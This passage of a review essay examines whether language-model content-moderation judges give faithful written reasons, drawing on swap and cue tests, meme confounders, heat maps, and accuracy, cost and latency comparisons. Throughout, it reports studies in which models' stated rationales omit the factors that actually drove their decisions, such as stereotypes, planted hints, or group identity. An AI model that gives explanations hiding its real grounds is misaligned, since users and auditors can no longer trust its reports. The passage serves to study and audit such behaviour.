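|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.677 | 0.813 | 92.2% |
| Llama, 8B | 0.640 | 0.751 | 92.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.195 | 0.156 | 85.3% |
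| Gemma, 2B | 0.294 | 0.096 | 70.4% |
| Gemma, 9B | 0.447 | 0.554 | 83.8% |
| Gemma, 27B | 0.365 | 0.334 | 85.1% |

The Mistral model and the largest Gemma model were about equally accurate on HateCheck, but masking the quoted words had a much larger effect on Gemma by this measure. Accuracy therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether a model quotes the words it relied on. The scores are rough because they mix hateful and harmless labels, which makes a model's score depend partly on how often it flags posts. Redundant words also distort them, as in other deletion tests.

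Rationales can also be too generic to distinguish one verdict from another. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines how language models treat slurs that a group has reclaimed. The models often disagreed about the label, but their rationales had an average similarity above 0.9 for every pair of models, on a scale where 1 means the same text. Part of that similarity is an artefact of the measure, BERTScore, which tends to be high for any two English passages on the same subject. But if two models reach opposite verdicts in nearly the same words, a user can't rely on the wording to predict the next verdict. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also produced the same rationale every time they judged a post again, which shows that their rationales were repeatable but not whether they were true.

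### Swaps in hiring, lending and medicine

Most research on unfaithful reasons is about tasks other than moderation. In one of the first demonstrations, published in 2023, Turpin and colleagues took ambiguous questions about two people, designed to bring out social stereotypes, and added weak evidence that could support either answer. According to Matton and colleagues' summary, the models' explanations cited that evidence to justify stereotyped choices and did not mention the stereotype.

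Matton and colleagues reused those questions and added others from medical licensing exams to test three models from 2024 or earlier. On their test, a score of 1 means that explanations cite concepts in line with the concepts' measured effects.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

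Each set has only 30 questions, so GPT-4o's score on social bias could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86. The individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked who was generally incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03 on the answer, and never cited their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64.

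GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose between the men, so it was not calling the poorer one incompetent. It gave the question's ambiguity as its reason. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o frequently picked the man who was asking for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered a caution learned in safety training, and the explanations didn't disclose this. A moderation judge could have the same problem. Training might make it wary of any post about religion, while its rationale cited the rule on violence.

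Tests on newer models have found similar omissions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built software that proposes features that might sway a decision, adds or removes each one, and checks whether the model's reasoning cites it. They tested seven models on simulated hiring, loan and university admission decisions. When a loan application mentioned that the applicant belonged to a minority religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved it 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. Given two applications with identical finances, it treated the debt as decisive in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

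That 12.4% articulation rate isn't typical, because the software reports only features that models cite less than 30% of the time. Models often mentioned what influenced them. For example, Spanish fluency affected hiring decisions in all seven models, and six cited it too often for it to count as hidden. Only QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, usually left it out.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reverses the test in a study of software that matches patients to clinical trials. The study took the records of patients a model had rejected and edited them so that the stated obstacles no longer applied. GPT-4.1 changed its decision in 65.0% of valid cases and GPT-5 in 59.5%. In the remaining cases, the model still rejected the patient even though its stated reasons no longer applied. The equivalent in moderation would be a judge that still flags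 a post after the user has fixed the stated violation.

### Hints and labels that should not matter

Cue tests have generally given worse results than swaps. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models by planting hints alongside ordinary questions. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports that the models seldom revealed a hint in their traces, even when it had clearly influenced the answer. The test did not involve moderating posts, and the models are now old, but the finding suggests that a longer trace is not automatically more complete.

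Tapwal and colleagues studied language models as judges of summaries, not of posts. They gave five small open models two summaries with the same content and varied only the labels, which stated whether a language model or older software had written each one. Some labels were true, some were false and some were impressive but meaningless badges. The judges' explanations changed substantially even when a false label didn't change the verdict. The reported difference, about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, is hard to believe because, under the published formula, the paired explanations would have to be nearly opposite in meaning. The finding that the explanations changed is more credible than the reported size of the change.

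In another condition, the judge gave a verdict on summaries with false labels and then saw the true labels. Judges revised their verdicts 75–85% of the time, even though the text of the summaries hadn't changed. Asking them to work through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made almost no difference. Revisions fell to 5–22% when Tapwal and colleagues had the judge first write notes with quotations on each criterion, which it could not edit later, and then score and rank the summaries from those notes alone.

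Some of that improvement probably comes from ties, because judges that had to lock their evidence called most equal pairs equal, and a later label has less to overturn in a tie. The experiments also have no confidence intervals. But the idea would be easy to apply to moderation. A judge could quote the relevant words and rules, then choose a label from those notes, before it saw that 200 users had reported the post.

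A fixed list of criteria can make the problem worse. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, judges with the list favoured that summary more than judges without it did. The judges with the list also cited the padding as a merit in 48–70% of their explanations, compared with 30–55% for the others. A moderation template with a box for every rule could likewise give a model more places to justify a verdict it had reached for another reason.

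Rationales from models that judge recorded speech can also omit what moved the verdict. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), changes in loudness shifted the preferences of a judge called UniSRM, but the researchers found no words about loudness in the rationales they checked. Repetition was the most frequently mentioned cue, but it appeared in only 5.7% to 27.9% of rationales, depending on the model.

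### Does a larger model help?

Supporters of language-model judges can reply that much of this evidence comes from small or old models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, from September 2026, gives them the strongest support. It tested ten models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each model had to edit a text to flip its own verdict. Each doubling in size raised the success rate by 12 percentage points. Larger models' edits also fell more often on words that people had marked as evidence.

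The larger models don't seem to have succeeded by rewriting more of the text, since their edits stayed about as close to the original as the smaller models' did. A more serious limitation is that the test measures editing skill. A model that can turn a bad review into a good one may reliably flip its verdict without being able to identify which word led to the original verdict.

In one version of the same experiments, the researchers asked the model to identify the reasons for its verdict before making the edit. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked, but they flipped the verdict less often. A platform that chose its prompt by how sensible the explanations looked would still have picked this version.

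Other studies do not show a steady benefit from size.

| Study | Task | Larger or newer models |
|---|---|---|
| *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* | Reviews and inference | Better, by 12 points per doubling |
| Hu and Lee | Hate speech | Gemma 9B better than 2B, but 27B worse than 9B |
| Matton and colleagues | Social bias and medicine | GPT-3.5 scored above GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
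| *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* | Clinical trials | GPT-5 slightly worse than GPT-4.1 |
| Mayne and colleagues | Predictions from tables of data | Better within Qwen3, no clear trend among GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 |

These studies measure different things, so the rows don't contradict one another outright. Together they suggest that very small models explain themselves badly and that, beyond a modest size, making models larger has no reliable effect on their explanations. Mayne and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own results, and they also found only limited gains from having models reason harder. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. The four models Wang and Song tested are fast and cheap, which makes them realistic for moderating millions of posts, but their results don't show what the best available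 model would do.

### What an incomplete reason can still predict

Another reply is that written reasons leave things out but are still informative. The best evidence for this comes from Mayne and colleagues, who measured how much an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answer to a related case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used other language models as the readers. The 7,000 pairs of cases covered subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, but not moderation.

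Explanations improved readers' predictions for every model. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of readers' wrong predictions.

Any sensible commentary on the case could have provided some of this benefit. But when the researchers had other models explain the same answers, those explanations helped less, even when the other model was stronger. A model's account of its own answer seems to contain some information that another model cannot reconstruct. This is the best argument for preferring a judge's own rationale to one that a separate chatbot writes afterwards.

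Mayne and colleagues also object to using cue tests as evidence against current models. These tests depend on a model following a planted hint or making a reasoning error, which better models do less often, so the tests may eventually have nothing to measure, whether or not the explanations have improved. The objection is weaker for swap tests in moderation, because Hy4 and DeepSeek treated women differently without being tricked into it.

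The explanations could also mislead. In roughly 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five readers predicted the wrong answer after reading one (7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5). In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle that with equal numbers it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle implied continuing both times, but the model's choice depended on gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

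That example resembles the karaoke case, but it was not typical. The researchers found that misleading explanations of income predictions were most strongly associated with education and occupation, and were not associated with sex, race or age. They concluded that the models mostly had trouble describing complicated judgements and were not covering up social bias.

The conclusion may not carry over to moderation. The income task asks the model to predict a person's income from census data that include sex and race, so citing them is a natural part of the answer. A policy against hate speech protects every religion equally, so a judge that wrote "flagged because the neighbours are Muslim" would show that it had broken the policy it was applying. Loan decisions are closer to moderation in this respect, and Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned religion in about one in eight of the loan decisions that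 flipped.

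## What changes when the post contains an image or video?

When a post contains a picture, the verdict may be due to the words, the picture or their combination. Memes, which usually put a short caption over a picture, are the hardest case. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is a compliment over a photo of roses but an insult over a photo of a skunk. Neither the caption nor the skunk photo is offensive alone.

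The karaoke post could change in the same way. "My Muslim neighbours killed it at karaoke" is still praise when it appears over a photo of people singing, but it becomes a joke that Muslims are terrorists if the photo shows a bombed concert hall.

### Memes with one part changed

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built a dataset for this problem. They started with more than a million images from public social media groups and narrowed them to about 46,000 candidate memes. They dropped memes with slurs, because those can be judged hateful without the picture. Annotators then rebuilt memes using stock photos, and other annotators rated the results for hate.

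For each hateful meme, the annotators looked for *benign confounders*, which are copies with the picture or the caption changed just enough to make the meme harmless. For the skunk meme, one confounder replaces the skunk with roses, and another keeps the skunk but changes the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell". The dataset, Hateful Memes, has 10,000 memes. In its test set, 40% are hateful only through the combination of picture and caption, 10% are hateful through the picture or the caption alone, 40% are confounders and 10% are other harmless memes.

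A system that reads only the caption has to give the skunk and the roses the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong. Memes designed this way are still hard for recent classifiers that see only the caption or only the image. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), the best such classifier had a macro-F1 (an accuracy measure averaged over the two labels) of 0.53, against 0.80 for a model that used both.

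The confounders also serve as ready-made swap tests, but these swaps should reverse the verdict, unlike the earlier change from "Muslim" to "Christian", which should not affect it. If the verdict stays the same when roses replace the skunk, any rationale that cited the skunk is in doubt.

However, a model could pass many of the caption swaps by learning that descriptive captions are safe. According to *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020), most of the hateful memes were made harmless with a new caption that describes the picture. The picture swaps are also crude, since they replace everything in the picture at once.

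Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) made finer swaps in *FBHM*. They designed 500 memes and produced ten versions of each, changing only the group mentioned. Models did much worse on this set than on Hateful Memes. GPT-5-mini's macro-F1, for example, fell from 73.6 to 50.2 out of 100. The researchers take such drops as proof that models rely on shortcuts, such as associations with particular groups. But the set includes deliberately difficult memes, such as ones that hide a slur in algebra, and these may explain part of the drop.

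Harmless memes that named a group in distorted lettering were the largest source of false flags for several models, including GPT-5-mini. The researchers suggest that the distorted lettering hid the friendly meaning but left the group's name readable. Something similar may have happened to the karaoke post.

### How a reason about a picture can go wrong

A language-model judge can misread an image, for example by mistaking smoke over a concert hall for stage fog, or quote words that do not appear in it. It can also decide from the caption alone but describe the image in its explanation, as if it had used both. A reader who has the image can catch a misreading or an invented quotation, but cannot tell from an accurate description whether the image affected the decision.

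An auditor can show the difference by replacing one part of the post at a time. Suppose a judge flags the bombed-hall version of the karaoke meme because "the wrecked hall turns 'killed it' into a joke about terrorism". The auditor then submits two more versions.

| Version | Judge that needs both parts | Judge that uses only the caption | Judge that uses only the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombed hall, karaoke caption | Flags | Flags | Flags |
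| People singing, karaoke caption | Clears | Flags | Clears |
| Bombed hall, "Fire crews at the scene last night" | Clears | Clears | Flags |

All three judges could give the same reason for the first version. If a judge also flags the version with people singing, the wrecked hall was not needed for its verdict, whatever reason it gave.

If the judge clears the bombed-hall meme, the auditor can test for a misreading by replacing the picture with an accurate written description and running the judge again. If the judge now flags the post, it probably misread the picture. If it still clears the post, it probably failed to work out what the picture and caption mean together. Invented quotations are easier to detect, since software can search the caption for the quoted words.

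The auditor has to test the picture and the text separately. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) gave the model about 500 memes, and it refused to process 144. They resubmitted those 144 pictures without their captions. The model refused 72 again, so they attributed those refusals to the picture and the other 72 to the caption. But they never submitted the captions alone, so some of the refusals they attributed to the caption could have come from the combination of picture and caption. The test therefore can't support their conclusion that the model's safety filters ignore how picture and text interact.

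Software can edit part of a picture instead of replacing all of it. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) describes a program that finds the visual features an explanation cites, edits them in the image and checks whether the answer and explanation change. Tests on 120 general questions about images showed substantial gaps between the features cited in models' explanations and those that affected their answers. For the karaoke meme, the program could make the hall look undamaged and leave the street unchanged. The auditor would still need a control edit, because an image editor may change other details too.

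Some models seem to ignore the pictures they write about. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that when models' reasoning traces mix text with visual information, corrupting the visual information leaves the answers almost unchanged, while corrupting the text changes them considerably. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) found only a weak link between correct answers and reasoning steps that match the image. Neither result is about moderation, but both suggest that a correct label is not enough reason to trust a model's image-based explanation for it.

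### Correct verdicts with the wrong words

*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of memes by Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (not the paper on attributions with the same short title), gives examples from moderation. The researchers gave 500 items from the Hateful Memes dataset, half of them hateful, to four models that are now old (LLaVA-7B, Qwen2-7B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku). They prompted each model for a label and then a brief justification.

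An accuracy score counts a correct flag as a success even when the model's explanation is wrong. GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme about Black children, but its justification objected to a harmless meme template about white people and left out the caption's line about a shooting range. LLaVA correctly flagged a meme attacking feminists, but quoted the phrase "the most dangerous people on the planet", which was not in the meme.

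The models wrote each justification after the label, so the justifications don't establish that the models based these decisions on the wrong features, as the researchers conclude. GPT-4o mini may have flagged the meme because of the shooting range and then generated a poor explanation. Deleting that line and running the model again would help settle the question. The study describes only these two cases and doesn't report how often they occur.

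The written reasons were more useful when two models failed to flag a hateful meme that puts the caption "family trip in Mexico" over a picture of a border agent with a distressed migrant family. Claude 3 Haiku's reason described a family trip, with no sign that the model had used the picture. Qwen2's reason described the agent and the migrants correctly but identified nothing offensive in the combination. These reasons suggest that Claude 3 Haiku might have missed the picture and Qwen2 might have missed the joke, which a classifier's score could not have indicated.

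### Do models mention what they saw?

A cue test can measure how often models leave the picture out of their reasons. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran a large one on depth perception rather than moderation. Each of their 100 questions asked which of two objects in a photo, one in a red box and the other in a blue box, was closer to the camera. The researchers then added cues to the text or the image.

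| Cue in the text | Corresponding cue in the image |
|---|---|
| A hint that names an answer | A hint written on the picture |
| Asterisks around one answer | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the answers | Which object is on the left |

The researchers measured how strongly a cue affected a model by comparing the model's accuracy when the cue pointed to the right answer and when it pointed to the wrong one.

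The 12 models fell into three classes. Six, from the Llama, Qwen and InternVL families, had ordinary instruction training. Two, LLaVA-CoT and VLM-R1, learned to reason by imitating worked examples. The other four, QVQ, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for correct answers.

Models in the first two classes practically never named the cues, even those with a large effect. Training on examples of reasoning made no clear difference. The four models trained by reinforcement learning named the cues much more often, but they named image cues less often than text cues, and almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or an object's position. The researchers could see only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning trace, so they may have missed some mentions.

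In some traces, the model argued for one answer and then gave the other. In one, it observed that a refrigerator looked smaller and further away than a door, and then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. These reversals were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer. They were rarer with image cues, which models also mentioned least often.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models name a cue as a reason for their answer when relying on it sounds reasonable. They tested this on two sets of ordinary photos. When models sorted birds into water birds and land birds, the background often influenced the answer, and the models named it as a reason 41% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. When models judged whether celebrities had blond hair, gender could act as a cue because most of the blond people in the set were women. Eleven of the 12 models never gave gender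 as a reason, and the twelfth did so 1% of the time.

Gender had much less effect than the background, which makes the contrast less clear. One InternVL model's accuracy was 91% when gender pointed to the right answer and 89% when it pointed to the wrong one, so there was little use of gender to report. Still, Qwen's largest model had a gap of ten points and never gave gender as a reason. In moderation, the equivalent would be a judge that flags a meme partly because the person in it wears a headscarf, but cites the caption as its reason.

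A newer study, *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026), found a problem with counting mentions. It tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the colours of polygons, using 50 scenes that the model got right without cues. When marks on the picture indicated a wrong answer, the model gave that answer 44 times and mentioned the marks in only 4 of those cases. When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model gave it 49 times, and 43 of the explanations mentioned a cue.

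A simple articulation rate would therefore have risen from 9% to 88%, even though the model was making more mistakes. In 35 of the 49 cases, the explanation mentioned the written hint but not the marks, and only 8 explanations mentioned the marks. An auditor of memes should count mentions of the caption and the picture separately.

Current commercial models differ in how often they mention the misleading cues they follow. On the polygons, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the cues in 20 of 42 cases and mentioned at least one of them every time. GPT-6 Luna followed them in 12 of 34 cases and did not mention them in half of those explanations. On questions about artistic style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna followed them in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. These samples are too small to rank the models, and Rahimiakbar and colleagues counted any mention of a cue, even when the explanation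 rejected it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't stop a caption from overriding the picture either. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading captions substantially reduced the robustness of models trained this way. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that the 18 models it tested tended to commit to an answer early and then reinforce it as they reasoned. A model could therefore describe the picture in detail after it has in effect settled on its verdict.

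### What a heat map leaves out

A trained classifier writes no explanation, so it can't invent a phrase in one. Its decision on a meme can come with a heat map of the picture and an attribution score for each word of the caption. If the picture shows a wrecked concert hall, the map might be brightest over the building. That shows a moderator where to look, but not whether the classifier responded to the wreckage, the crowd outside or the shape of the roof.

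Heat maps also handle combinations badly. A heat map can highlight both a suspicious picture and a suspicious caption without showing whether the classifier gives a high score only when the two occur together or adds up points for each.

| Version | Classifier that combines | Classifier that adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bombed hall, karaoke caption | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bombed hall, neutral caption | 0.10 | 0.50 |
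| Neutral picture, karaoke caption | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Neutral picture, neutral caption | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For the first version, SHAP assigns 0.40 to the picture and 0.40 to the caption in both classifiers, so the attributions don't show which classifier responds to the combination. Both classifiers also label the confounders correctly at a threshold of 0.8. An auditor can tell them apart only by their scores for the separate versions. A written reason can at least include the claim that the picture changes the caption's meaning, which the auditor can then test.

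Covering parts of a meme can also fail to show which ones led to the verdict. Bhaskar and colleagues masked parts of the picture and text in 200 memes and reran an adapted version of Qwen3, an open model. For 42 of the 50 hateful memes that it had correctly flagged, no single mask changed the verdict. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model had combined picture and text into one robust idea.

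Redundancy could explain it equally well, because if the wreckage fills half the picture, covering one piece leaves plenty of it visible. No mask changed the verdict in 31 of the 50 harmless memes that the model had wrongly flagged either, so a stable verdict is not evidence of good reasoning. In all these cases, a map of the regions that changed the verdict would be blank.

### Turning the meme into text first

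Pan, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read as You See*, avoid heat maps by turning the whole problem into text. Their system, U-CoT+, works in three steps:

answer to question i = vision model(meme, question i)

description = language model(all the answers)

verdict and rationale = language model(description, guidelines)

Pan and colleagues first ask a model what is in the meme. If it contains people, the model gets separate questions about features such as race, gender, disability, physical appearance and celebrity status. They ask about each one because models with safety training tend to write "a person" and leave out details that a hateful joke depends on. A second model merges the answers into one description, then judges it step by step using human-written guidelines.

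U-CoT+ is easier to audit than a judge given the picture directly, because the picture can influence the verdict only through the description. A moderator can compare the description with the meme to spot a misreading. An auditor can change "bombed hall" to "crowded hall" in the description and rerun the last step, without editing the image. The rationale could still be wrong about how the model used the description, but the auditor can test it like any other text rationale.

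However, the judging model cannot use anything the description omits. One meme in the study linked a picture of Anne Frank, who died in a Nazi concentration camp, to a joke about ash. The vision model did not identify her, so the judging model could not connect the picture to the joke. The system also performed poorly on blurred, abstract or text-heavy memes, such as edited screenshots of chats. In such cases the rationale could faithfully explain a decision based on a wrong or incomplete description of the meme, and someone who read only the text would not notice.

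Better descriptions did not reliably help. When Pan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini instead of smaller vision models to describe the memes, accuracy on Hateful Memes rose slightly with one judging model and fell slightly with another. They conclude that vision is not the main bottleneck. That may be true on average, but average accuracy is weak evidence about the memes that depend on recognising one face.

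I also worry about the questions, because they put a person's race into the judge's input even when it isn't in the caption. If a group's name alone makes a model more likely to flag a post, U-CoT+ could lead the judge to flag a harmless photo. This would at least be easy to test by changing only the group named in the written description.

The guidelines influence how the judge interprets the description. Without them, the model took one meme about a Middle Eastern man and a plane to be a joke about wealth, but with them it recognised an allusion to the September 11 attacks. The guidelines also tell the model not to assume that a meme is playful, and Pan and colleagues found that applying them rigidly led it to flag ordinary political satire. A platform could at least read this instruction and change it.

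### Video

All of these experiments used still pictures, so they give no direct evidence about explanations for video. Explanations for video are likely to have the same faults, and there are more places for them to occur. Many systems look at only a sample of frames, so a rationale could describe those frames accurately and still miss an offending moment that falls between them. Rationales can also omit important features of the sound, as the speech judge UniSRM's rationales seem to have omitted loudness.

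An auditor can extend the swap test to video by changing only the soundtrack or only the on-screen text. In a clip of the karaoke night, replacing the applause with gunfire should change the verdict, and the new rationale should mention the sound. If a slur appears in both the speech and the on-screen text, the auditor has to remove it from both at once.

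## What is given up for written reasons, and can the two systems be combined?

Requiring a written reason with every verdict may make a platform's moderation less accurate, more expensive and slower. Published comparisons are only a partial guide to the loss of accuracy, because researchers usually tell the language models to answer in one word.

### Accuracy on the same posts

| Data | Measure | Zero-shot judges | Alternative |
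|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube videos | Accuracy | 65–70% | Commercial classifiers, 50% and 56% |
| Videos that advertisers might avoid | F1 | 0.86–0.91 | Human reviewers, 0.98 |
| Memes about COVID-19 | Accuracy | 62–79% | Classifier trained on the same dataset, 88% |

The language-model judges outperformed the classifiers only in the first comparison. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models, all now old, with two classifiers, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool. It gave the language models the titles of YouTube videos and asked whether each video was harmful. Half of the videos were harmful, and the harms ranged from hate to clickbait and gambling.

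The judges' lead is smaller on F1, which combines the share of harmful videos a system catches with the share of its flags that are right. Both classifiers scored about 66 out of 100, and the judges scored between 64.5 and 70. But a tool that flagged every video would have scored 66.7 on this data, and Perspective's reported figures imply that it flagged about 98% of them. Perspective rates how toxic a text is, and a title that promotes gambling need not be toxic, so the result is better evidence against using a mismatched classifier than against classifiers in general. The labels treated as correct came from a majority vote among experts, crowdworkers and a GPT model, which may have helped OpenAI's models a little.

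In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), Levi, Levi and colleagues at Zefr, a brand-safety company, studied brand safety, which means keeping adverts away from content the advertiser wants to avoid. They turned each policy into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video features alcohol, and counted any "yes" as a violation. The best models had an F1 of 0.91 on 1,500 videos, against 0.98 for professional reviewers. The comparison favours the reviewers somewhat, because a senior colleague scored them by checking a sample of their decisions, while the models had to match those same reviewers' labels.

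Two models classified a video titled "grass dealer", about a lawn-care company, as drug content. The Gemini models classified adult content about sex toys as children's content. Levi and colleagues suspect that the word "toys" caused this second error, but the models had answered only yes or no, so there was no written explanation to check.

In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) tested newer models they picked from a leaderboard in April 2026. On 354 memes, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right label 78.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 69.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.4% and Kimi K2.6 61.8%. Sharma and Patil's classifier, trained on other memes from the same dataset, averaged 88.0%. Their prompt allowed the language models to output only a 0 or a 1.

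### Why the winner changes

Trained classifiers usually outperform zero-shot judges when labelled data is available. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from TikTok, reports a test of an open language model on videos. Without any moderation training, the model had an F1 of 31, compared with 37 for an older video classifier. Fine-tuning on a mixed dataset, including about 100,000 labelled moderation examples, raised its F1 to 61. The older classifier had needed about 50 times as much human-labelled data, so the language model was a better starting point for training, even though it scored lower before fine-tuning.

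A few labels can also help a judge without training it. When Bonagiri and colleagues put 14 labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on titles and thumbnails rose from 70% to 80%. Eight examples did nearly as well. But their software picked different examples to suit each video, so a platform would need a larger labelled pool to choose from.

The clarity of the policy matters too. Sharma and Patil's prompt defined a harmful meme as one that causes harm or has the potential to, which leaves almost everything to the judgment of whoever applies it. Their classifier didn't need a good definition, because it learned from the annotators' labels which memes counted as harmful. On a second dataset, it barely beat Gemma 3, a zero-shot model from Google, at detecting hate (71.4% against 70.4%), but won easily at detecting harm (86.9% against 62.7%). Hate has a narrower definition, which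 may explain the difference. The evidence is weak, though, because GPT-5.5 drafted the second dataset's labels, so the classifier was partly learning to reproduce GPT-5.5's judgments of harm.

Longer definitions don't always help. Bonagiri and colleagues added a definition of each harm and gained at most 0.37 percentage points, whereas detailed rules improved F1 by up to 25% in Majumdar and colleagues' tests on Bluesky posts. A model's training already covers roughly what clickbait means, but a platform has to spell out its own exceptions.

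A classifier's advantage can also disappear when the posts change. After training on memes about the LGBTQ+ movement, Sharma and Patil's classifier was right about 76.9% of similar memes but only 61.1% of the Hateful Memes test set. A platform that changes its rules can expect some similar loss of accuracy until reviewers have labelled new examples, which a judge doesn't need.

A model's age matters less predictably. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 0.01 above its predecessor on brand safety, while the four models from 2026 differed by up to 17 points on the COVID-19 memes. Stronger models have since come out and may have narrowed the gap with the trained classifier.

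### What explaining first does to accuracy

None of those comparisons measures how much performance is lost when a model has to write a reason. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) come closer in *ExPO-HM*. They trained small open models from the Qwen family on labels alone, then compared the models' F1 scores (out of 100) when they answered directly and when they had to write an explanation first.

| Memes | 7B model, label only | 7B model, explanation first | 3B model, label only | 3B model, explanation first |
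|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 75.0 | 74.5 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| MAMI (misogyny) | 78.1 | 72.8 | 77.9 | 69.2 |
| PrideMM (LGBTQ+) | 75.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 63.2 |

Explaining first lowered every score, and the smaller model's scores fell more. Part of the loss is probably because the models had been trained only on labels, not explanations. Before this training, explaining first had mixed effects. The 7-billion-parameter model gained six points on Hateful Memes and lost six on PrideMM.

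### Would the same post get the same verdict again?

Judges disagree even when given the same prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 33 more of the 354 memes correctly than GPT-5.5 did, so they must have disagreed on at least 33. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems and found that identical sentences could get very different scores. If a platform switched to another company's model, the karaoke post might reappear even if the rules stayed the same.

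The wording of the prompt also matters, as Spotify's tests with rewritten policies showed. TikTok's fine-tuned model had F1 scores between 58.5 and 61.3 across four versions of its question. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on wording, formatting and the choice of examples. Their gain of 0.37 points from longer definitions is a net figure, so many verdicts could have changed in opposite directions.

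A trained classifier avoids most of this, but its training involves chance, such as the random starting values of some weights. Gomez and colleagues showed in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) that classifiers that perform equally well on average can give opposite verdicts on the same post, even when they differ only in those random choices. Two classifiers that each judge 88% of memes correctly could disagree on up to 24% if they made their mistakes on different memes.

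The most accurate explanation for a decision on a borderline post might be that last month's training run happened to put the post just above the threshold. An attribution or a judge's rationale wouldn't show the user this, because each describes only one model's decision. Finding out whether another equally good model would have made the same decision requires running that model.

### Cost and delay

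Levi and colleagues spent $25 on GPT-4o mini for all 1,500 videos, $56 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and $419 on GPT-4o. Human review cost $974, or about 65 cents a video, compared with about 1.7 cents for GPT-4o mini.

Images from the videos accounted for 92% of the GPT-4o mini bill. The model took in 335 million tokens and wrote about 124,000. A 150-token written reason for every video would have added 225,000 output tokens. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, but for video a short reason would still be a small part of the bill.

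A single meme or line of text gives a model much less to read, so the text it writes makes up more of the cost. Asking for a one-character answer doesn't necessarily avoid that cost, because the model may write out its reasoning first. In Sharma and Patil's test, Kimi K2.6 generated about 845 tokens per meme, nearly all of them before a final 0 or 1, and was the least accurate of the four models. Claude Opus 4.6 generated about 34 per meme and was the most accurate. A platform can therefore pay for long reasoning and get less accurate verdicts, with no explanation to show the user.

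The delay caused by writing reasons is a bigger problem than the financial cost. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed several safety models with 8 billion parameters that check chatbot conversations.

| Model | Time to the label | Extra time for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (label only) | 29 ms | None available |
| ThinkGuard (label, then explanation) | 38 ms | 1,453 ms |
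| GuardReasoner (explanation, then label) | 792 ms | None needed |

GuardReasoner took 27 times as long as Llama Guard 3 to reach a label, though it was also much more accurate. ThinkGuard avoids this delay by giving the label first. The platform can then act at once and ask for the explanation later, but that explanation can't have influenced the label. Multimodal judges can be far slower. Bonagiri and colleagues report 10 to 30 seconds per item when the prompt included thumbnails and examples. That delay is tolerable for a queue of reported videos but not for live chat.

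### Four ways to combine them

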